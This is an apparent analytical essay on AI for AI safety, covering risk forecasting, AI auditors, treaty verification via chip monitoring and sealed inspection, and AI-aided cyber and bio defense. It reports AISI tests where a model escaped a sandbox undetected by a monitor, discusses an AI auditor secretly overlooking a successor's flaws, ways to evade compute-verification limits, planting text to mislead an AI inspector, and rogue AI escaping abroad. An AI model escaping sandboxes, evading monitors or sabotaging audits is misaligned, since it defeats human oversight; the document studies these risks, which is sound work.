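A company can test a model for dangers only after training it. By then, someone could steal the model, or the company could already be using it internally. To decide whether to pause before training, the company needs a forecast of what the next model will be able to do, and AI has become good at some kinds of forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine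 them. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

The comparison is weakened because the human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that with several systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually win by luck.

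Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of the frozen baseline, since people and AI forecast the same events in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters competed on 99 questions against a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935) (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Even so, both sets of results indicate that the best AI forecasting is now about as accurate as that of expert humans on questions of this kind.

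A typical question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Forecasting the next model's benchmark scores, or how long a task it can complete by METR's measure, is fairly similar, because there are records of earlier models and the answer is known within months. Forecasting whether the model will cause a catastrophe is much harder, because there are no past cases and no later result would show whether 1% or 5% was the better estimate.

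A good tournament score is also weak evidence of skill with small probabilities. ForecastBench uses a form of the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true risk is 5% and a forecaster puts it at 1%, the error worsens the score by an average of (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. Superforecasters once led the best models by 0.017, a gap that the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of AI progress. Underestimating a catastrophic risk fivefold would therefore worsen the score by only about a tenth of that gap. The same error would matter far more in the earlier example, because a company that wrongly started from 1% would see no need to stop.

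Evaluators can get around part of this problem by asking forecasters to predict warning signs that can later be measured. For example, AISI tells models to escape from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and records how often they succeed without alerting a monitor that sees only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, up from less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. A forecaster who had predicted this jump would deserve more trust about the next one. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from an escape rate still requires an argument, and no tournament has tested whether AI is good at making it.

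### When a developer's own AI does the checking

The company that tests a model has usually built it and wants to sell it. Increasingly, it also has one of its own models do the checking. OpenAI, for example, uses auditing agents to look for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI companies now oversee the agents working inside them mainly with AI monitors, which are often built from the companies' own internal models.

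This creates a conflict of interest for the company, which chooses the auditor, writes its instructions and decides which findings to follow up. The auditor may have one too, because if it has goals of its own and expects its successor to share them, it has a reason to overlook problems. Deliberately overlooking them would be the kind of sabotage that Carlsmith fears, and it would be hard to notice because the report would look the same as one from an honest auditor that missed the problems. Even an auditor without such goals may miss flaws it shares with its successor, since the company probably trained both in similar ways.

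Planted flaws are again the best check on the auditor. The company can mix deliberately flawed models with the real ones and see whether the auditor reports them. This works only if the auditor can't tell which models are which. The company could also use a rival's model as a second auditor. The rival has an interest in finding fault, but this does little harm as long as people can verify the faults. However, few companies would want to show their secrets to a competitor's model. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, such as that the monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent operating out of control.

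Carlsmith warns that even if the AI evaluators are honest, people who hand over the work may come to understand the risks less well and then have more trouble noticing when the evaluators are wrong.

### Who can act on the answer

For now, the developer mainly decides whether to pause or continue. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes its own safety thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can revise them. In its August report, Anthropic announced new versions of two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps create novel biological or chemical weapons.

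Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for the previous model. Anthropic decided that this did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have. He disagrees with Anthropic's separate decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. A company that names no number in advance can explain away any result. The invented company, if it exceeded its 2% limit, would have to stop or openly break its own rule.

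Outside evaluators have recently gained better access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff in October, and it can require narrow redactions to what they publish but cannot veto it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators can check evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues had to take on trust, and they can embarrass a company that ignores them, but they cannot stop a release.

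AISI has no such power either. In August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended Britain's voluntary system of pre-release testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Each would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities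 grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of the three would give a finding of danger legal force. A regulator would still have to decide how far to trust a pass, and would probably need its own flawed models and auditors to do so. It would also have no authority over developers in other countries without an international agreement.

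## Can AI help people restrain AI development?

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several actors can exercise only together. He considers agreement between rival countries the hardest case. AI tools could also help most there, because rivals lack ways to bargain openly and check on each other.

### Slowing down alone or together

A developer acting alone can "burn" its lead time on safety work, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. A company that burns a six-month lead gets at most six months for safety work. Dropping out has no such limit, and the company can still publish safety research that others use, but the companies still in the race remain as dangerous as before. AI would help a lone developer mainly through tests and forecasts that show when to stop.

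Within a single country, the obvious tool for collective restraint is the law. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it, and thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners. No government has authority over all countries, so countries would have to restrain each other through treaties, inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or coercion. Coercion ranges from export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. It needs less consent than a treaty but brings a greater risk of war.

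### Why rivals might both hold back

Carlsmith uses a simple model to show that an AI race between two countries may be less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. In Carlsmith's model, each country believes that humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if both hold back.

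Some illustrative values make the incentives visible. Suppose a country values a world order that it leads at 1, one that the rivals share at 0.7, one that its rival leads at 0.4, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that a country that rushes expects to be first. Its expected payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the resulting order:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
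| **Country holds back** | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |

The country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (0.63 against 0.50) and by rushing if its rival rushes (0.50 against 0.16). The same is true for the rival. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by rushing whatever the other side did.

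The two countries cannot both be first, so at least one of them is wrong about the bottom right cell. If each has an even chance of winning, the payoff there falls to 0.33. That is still better than 0.16, so the game remains a stag hunt.

The same payoffs determine how much trust a country needs to hold back. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.63*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*), while rushing is worth 0.50 either way. Holding back is better once *q* exceeds about 72%. For a country that considers a rival-led world as bad as extinction, the threshold rises to 79%. Fear of losing raises the trust required, but it does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, and argues that the hard part of a treaty is assuring each side that the other complies.

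With other changes, the result no longer holds. A government that thinks its own rush carries a 20% risk expects 0.80 from rushing against a restrained rival, which beats 0.63. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning a race, it expects 0.48 when both rush, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. It would welcome a treaty but also want to break it. If it is certain of winning, it won't want the treaty. The result also depends on people using the time well. If mutual restraint lowered the risk only to 30%, it would be worth 0.49, and both sides would prefer to rush. Carlsmith adds that leaders may hold false beliefs or act irrationally, and that a leader who dismisses the danger will rush whatever anyone else does.

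AI could improve the odds in two ways. Better deals would raise the value of the shared outcome, and better verification would raise *q*.

### Finding a deal

An AI system that looks for deals would take in what each party wants and can accept, then propose agreements that all of them might sign. Forethought suggests it could explore a large range of possible deals and examine what different coalitions might think of each. A party could cheat by exaggerating its needs, as could the system's owner by tilting the proposals in its own favor.

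So far, models have been better at reaching agreements than at finding good ones. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models as negotiators on 160 tasks and measured how often they reached the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. Claude reached it 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's outcomes were both fair and efficient.

Models seem to negotiate poorly even when they read the other side correctly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were told what their counterparts valued. The models understood this accurately and early, but often made concessions without gaining anything they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the final deals. Requiring the models to name a trade before each offer made individual moves look shrewder but did not make the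 deals more efficient. Both studies predate the current models, which may do better.

### Negotiating in confidence

The role of neutral mediator may suit AI better, because a mediator does not have to bargain. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 privately interviewed the buyer and the seller after they struck a deal, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted.

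Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. People in the mediated group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people without a mediator. The revisions kept the original price in 73 of the 75 cases. They added terms that the original deals had mostly left out, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

People have more reason to confide once they have agreed on a price. Before then, a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it, because the seller could use it to charge more. Afterward, the buyer can safely mention the deadline and may learn that the seller also wants to finish quickly. Older software for improving finished deals achieved much less. In 2016 research by Gettinger and colleagues, which Yang and Nyarko discuss, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal ended up with a better one.

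The experiment had small stakes and measured people's satisfaction rather than their gains. The other group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. Treaties are also harder to negotiate than web domains because governments keep negotiating with each other, so a weakness that a country reveals this year could hurt it in next year's talks. The method needs a first agreement to improve on. Two governments that had already agreed to cap training could use it to work out inspection schedules, but it might not get them to agree on the cap.

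An AI mediator takes in each side's private priorities and produces a single proposal. Either side can lie to it, and whoever runs it may be able to read what they share in confidence. Even if the mediator is honest, its proposal can reveal private information. For example, if the proposal suddenly exempts one type of chip, one side can guess that the other asked for the exemption. Both sides must accept the proposal, which protects them from bad terms but doesn't prevent these leaks.

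### Monitoring chips and data centers

Most plans for verifying an AI treaty rely on chips, because training advanced AI takes a great many and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into keeping monitored data centers within the rules, tracking new chips into those data centers, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. It describes the first two as technically feasible today. Inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

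Monitoring starts with locating the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates inspector visits as established but invasive. A newer, less invasive method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. An operator might defeat this check by copying the chip's identifying key to a device closer to the server.

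Verifiers also need to know what the chips are doing. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype that measures only how much data passes between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together must constantly synchronize, while groups that answer users' questions can work separately. On a cluster of four chips, training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic as answering questions. Limiting traffic between groups to one megabyte per second would therefore allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractically slow.

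Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with a training method that synchronizes only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still large enough to trigger the alarm. Other ways of cheating look more likely to work. The prototype is software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the readings. The prototype also misses training that fits inside one group of chips, and may miss reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating answers to questions.

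These devices can run without AI, so AI labor would be more useful for designing them and for testing them with attacks before a government relies on them. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists on-chip monitoring mechanisms among the technologies that AI could help develop. This help could matter a great deal if a treaty suddenly became possible before the equipment was ready, though engineers would still have to build and install it.

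### Inspecting without learning secrets

Human inspectors can already visit data centers, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these visits are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The AI inspector from the earlier treaty example would avoid both problems and also protect trade secrets. Engineers have begun to work out what supporting systems it would need.

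*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes the following steps:

1. Devices on the data center's cables record the traffic and compute a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The other country receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random and demands the matching data.
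4. The operator feeds that data into a sealed computing environment, which checks it against the hashes and the rules.
5. The environment releases only the answer that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can repeat the calculations on its own hardware inside the sealed environment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device for the point where a data center connects to the outside world. The cost looks bearable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that recording devices inside a data center would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the center's construction cost.

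Random checks work well against a cheat who must stay hidden. If the other country checks a random 1% of the records, a violation that leaves one record escapes 99% of the time, but one that leaves 300 escapes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A cheating operator would do better to keep the forbidden work off the recorded cables, so the design also needs guards and physical inspections. The inspecting country could cheat too, by hiding something in its equipment that leaks the operator's secrets.

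False alarms may be as dangerous as cheating. The design would screen millions of workloads a day, so even one error per million would cause a dispute every day. The treaty will soon collapse if governments treat every error as a violation, but if they dismiss errors as malfunctions, a cheater can use the same excuse. The proposal therefore calls for both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, with more disclosure at each stage.

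AI could do the reading in the sealed environment, because there is far too much for people to read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, for example, automated code review to check that nobody is using forbidden new algorithms. But the operator might plant text in its files to mislead the AI, and neither country would want to rely on a model that the other had trained alone.

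Checking that developers stay under a cap is still much easier than deciding who may exceed it. Carlsmith thinks a good agreement should let developers take the next step once they can show that it is safe. A domestic regulator could read a company's safety case and keep the company's secrets. An international body would probably employ people from rival countries, and each government would assume that whatever they read would reach its adversary. He raises AI-assisted evaluation as one possible way around this. But the AI would have to judge whether a safety argument is sound, and evaluators already disagree about that even when no treaty is involved.

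### Searching for hidden projects

All this monitoring covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for the rest is the part most likely to fail. AI would search satellite images, electricity records, customs forms and sales documents, and list places to investigate. It could read far more of this material than human analysts can, but it cannot find chips that left no trace in it.

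Large data centers are easy to recognize by their cooling equipment. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with a tenth of that capacity can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Smaller sites also resemble many more legitimate data centers. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A government that tries to hide a site might succeed even with one that has the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

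Researchers using public information have traced about 78% (15.7 million) of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners but have located only 15%, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the sales records of companies like Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to the others.

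The higher figure is plausible because governments can demand records that outsiders never see, but it depends on those records being right. A seller's records would not show where smuggled chips ended up, though investigators could find some of them by other means. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

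Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the plan's calculations, a country using the missing 1.5% for a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. By a simpler calculation, the project would catch up with a paused leader in only about four years. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and a project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would need about six halvings to catch up.

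The two figures have different endpoints, and catching up with a paused leader is easier than gaining a decisive advantage. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed up progress. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, but he doubts that it could stay confident for decades.

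### Will anyone want to use the tools?

Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to restraint. A government with excellent inspectors can still refuse to sign an agreement. Because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, he thinks AI labor will probably do less for it than for alignment research. In the race model, an AI inspector might raise a government's confidence in its rival from 50% to 90%, which is enough to make holding back worthwhile. But it would not persuade a government that puts the risk of its own rush at 20%.

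He replies that AI can change which options are available. Governments are unlikely to spend effort on a treaty that they expect to fail, and an agreement that once required giving foreign inspectors full access to every laboratory might come to require only a sealed computer that gives a one-word verdict. Leaders would then need less political will to accept it. Carlsmith also expects their will to grow as the effects of AI become harder to deny. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people, as a precedent for a huge effort against a shared threat.

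The reply works best for governments that already fear the technology and mainly doubt each other. Worry alone does not produce a policy. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes. Yet none of the three bills in Congress has become law. The tools take time to build and test, so they would be most valuable if they were ready before a crisis made leaders willing to act.

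### Who controls the brakes

Tools for enforcing restraint can also concentrate power. A domestic regulator can oversee AI without owning any, just as an aviation authority certifies planes without building them, but rival countries may have no neutral regulator. Carlsmith worries that the job would fall to a single international project, or to one government with overwhelming military power. Policing research as well as chips would require much more intrusive surveillance. Restraint could also cause democratic countries to lose their lead over authoritarian ones.

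An unrestrained race can concentrate power too, in whichever company or government wins it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. For the AI inspector, this could mean that neither country can change its instructions alone, and that it stops working unless both renew the agreement.

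## Can AI make the world harder to attack?

Limits on AI development will never prevent every dangerous system, because a hidden project can escape inspection, a government can refuse to sign an agreement, and a careful developer can make a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many companies will soon have models as good at hacking as the one Anthropic was withholding from the public in May. If many developers have dangerous systems, safety depends partly on limiting the harm those systems can do.

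Suppose ten developers each lose control of a system, and each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Defenses that cut each system's chance to 1% would lower the total to about 10%, even if the developers were as careless as before. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the systems would probably try the same weak spots. Fixing a weak spot that much of the world shares, such as a flaw in widely used software, is therefore especially valuable.

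### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A software flaw can let an attacker in until it is fixed, which takes several steps. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the program's code. The maintainers then write and release a correction, called a patch, which everyone who runs the program has to install.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how much AI systems could do to find and patch software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026) analyzes the competition in detail. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real code in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a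 year earlier. The teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task.

These totals combine the work of all seven systems, so they overstate what any one of them could do. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA then paid the finalists to search important software outside the contest, and by March 2026 they had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

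Stronger models have since made finding flaws much easier. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners found flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier.

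By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company considers this an undercount because only some of the partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't check the figure because companies often fix their own products without announcing the flaws. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

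The best public record of what happens after discovery covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flags a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm it | 6,009 |
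| Anthropic reports it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |

The biggest drop comes at an early stage, because Claude finds possible flaws much faster than six security firms can reproduce them and write reports. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step", and some confirmed flaws are still waiting for a report. To avoid the delay, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review. In October it made this option available to any project that asks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

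Skipping the review moves the work to the maintainers, who have even less time. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that is only about 17% of all findings, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low-severity flaws and were still undecided on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Claude also exaggerates how serious its findings are. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026).

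VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them after early September, while Claude's list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. Its count comes from a list in which Anthropic marks individual findings as fixed. KIberblick notes that the dashboard's total of 629 patches also includes those from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. The dashboard's total is the better measure of safety, since a patch works even if its maintainer never replies. The dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so maintainers released about 208 in the following two months.

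Maintainers were releasing about 26 patches a week, and almost 4,500 reported findings had no known patch. At that rate, working through all of them would take more than three years. The real queue is shorter because some reports are wrong or duplicates, but new reports keep arriving. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

AI can write patches in addition to bug reports. OpenAI's rival program, Daybreak, includes Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's final. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the firm sending engineers to open-source projects with finished patches, new tests and other improvements. The models also save time on preparation, such as setting up "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. A custom fuzzing setup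 used to require a specialist, but a model built one in a day for zlib, a widely used compression library, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026).

OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. Maintainers accepted about one patch for every four issues, compared with one known patch for every eight of Anthropic's reports. This gap suggests that maintainers have more use for a tested patch than for another report, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's approach is better, because the programs count different things. Maintainers still have to read the patches carefully, because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

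### Getting the fix installed

A released patch protects only the people who install it. It can endanger everyone else, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. If most users install a patch within 30 days and an attacker needs 40 days to turn it into a working attack, most users are protected in time. If AI cuts the attacker's time to two days, those same users are exposed for up to four weeks.

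People who find flaws usually wait about 45 days after a patch is released before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. The delay protects users less when attackers can use AI to work out the details from the patch. Users also have more patches to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual.

Industrial controllers are harder to patch than browsers, which can update themselves overnight. A controller in a power station or water plant may have to keep running for months, and its operators need to test a patch first because a faulty one could stop the plant. Some older devices no longer get patches at all. Kovacs reports that Anthropic has brought in 11 firms to help defend such industrial systems. AI can identify exposed machines and test patches on a simulated copy, but somebody still has to schedule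 the shutdown or replace the device.

Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off unused services and keeping detailed logs. These measures make an intruder's next move harder to make and easier to notice.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which a search for flaws can't do. Engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Testing a login page with a million passwords shows only that it handles those million correctly, while a proof can cover every password anyone could type.

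Formal verification is rare because it takes so much labor. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's other software), which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of C code took about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 54 million lines of code in DARPA's final would take over a billion lines of proof and about 124,000 person-years.

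AI could greatly reduce the labor of proving that code is correct, and people would not have to trust the AI, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Carlsmith thinks that if AI can verify enough code, it could radically improve security across the world. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something important. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. People would have to read specifications carefully, including any that AI wrote, and most existing software has no full specification. Engineers would also have to rewrite code that is too tangled to verify, and they would need a new proof after every change.

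It is sensible to start with small programs that many others depend on. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that could have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The central requirement, that the library accept a certificate only if its signature is valid, is fairly easy to write down. Even a complete proof that the library meets this requirement would leave other ways to attack, because it assumes that the hardware works as described and can't stop an employee from telling an attacker the password.

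### Defending against biological attack

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) rate biology as strongly favoring the attacker, partly because nobody can fix a flaw in every human body the way software makers can update every copy of a program. This is the most lopsided rating in their comparison with cybersecurity, though they call their ratings speculative. A biological defense is also hard to test realistically, since nobody can release a dangerous pathogen to see whether the defense works.

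The first chance to stop a biological attack comes when someone orders DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare orders with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. A simple comparison can miss a sequence that someone has altered without changing its function. AI can help by predicting what the altered sequence would do, and by spotting a dangerous sequence that a customer has split between several orders. Better software is little use if the attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen, or a laboratory machine that prints DNA without screening. The slow step is getting every company and machine to screen, including machines already in laboratories.

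If a pathogen gets out anyway, early detection can greatly reduce the damage. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, responding nine days earlier means dealing with an eighth as many infections. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travelers, and AI can search the results for an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. Otto and SammyDMartin want AI to improve this kind of surveillance. But AI can only analyze samples that have been collected and sequenced, so the number of sampling sites, sequencing machines and trained staff would limit how much it could help.

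AI can also help design tests, treatments and vaccines, though design was already fast in the Covid-19 pandemic. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December, after trials in thousands of volunteers. Instant design would have made the vaccine available only days earlier. AI might help more by planning better trials or finding manufacturing faults, but volunteers still need time to develop immunity and encounter the disease, and factories still have to fill the vials.

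Otto and SammyDMartin mention vaccines that spread from person to person, which would avoid the slow work of injecting everyone. They question whether these would be legal or acceptable, with good reason, since the vaccines would reach people who hadn't consented.

Carlsmith's list also includes protective equipment and far-UVC, ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air and appears to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal light. These work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, so there is no need to wait for something new to be designed and tested. AI could help make lamps and masks cheaper, but somebody still has to manufacture them, install the lamps in buildings and stockpile the masks before an outbreak.

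### Detecting manipulation and rogue AI

An attacker who can't break into a system may be able to persuade someone to let them in. Carlsmith suggests AI tools that detect and block manipulation by other AI systems. One approach is to prove where a message or picture came from, for example with a camera that digitally signs each picture. Another is to have an AI read incoming messages and warn the recipient about pressure or deception. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest giving important people this kind of protection first.

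AI has already had a small success against fraud. Mythos Preview helped a bank, one of the Glasswing partners, stop a $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the payment approved. Fraud is a favorable case because the bank can call the customer to check whether the payment is genuine. There is no similarly simple way to check whether an AI advisor has gradually talked a minister into a bad policy, and a tool that flags every persuasive argument would be useless. Defenses that depend on hardware are also slow to take effect, since signatures on pictures help little until most cameras and phones produce them and people have learned to distrust pictures without one.

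A rogue AI that has escaped needs computers, and will probably need money and accounts too. Trustworthy AI could monitor for signs of this, such as stolen payment details used to rent servers, or many accounts that act in coordination. AI companies monitor their own agents, but elsewhere no single organization has all the evidence, because a cloud provider can see the rented servers while a bank can see the payments.

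Defenders would also have to stop a rogue AI after detecting it. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that a defensive AI would have to obey laws that a rogue AI would ignore. A security company can usually act only on its clients' systems, and the police can act only in their own country and after someone has broken the law. The rogue AI may have copied itself abroad before the police get a warrant and someone unplugs the machines. Sharing the clues and getting permission to act on them would be the slowest steps, so companies and governments would have to arrange both before an escape.

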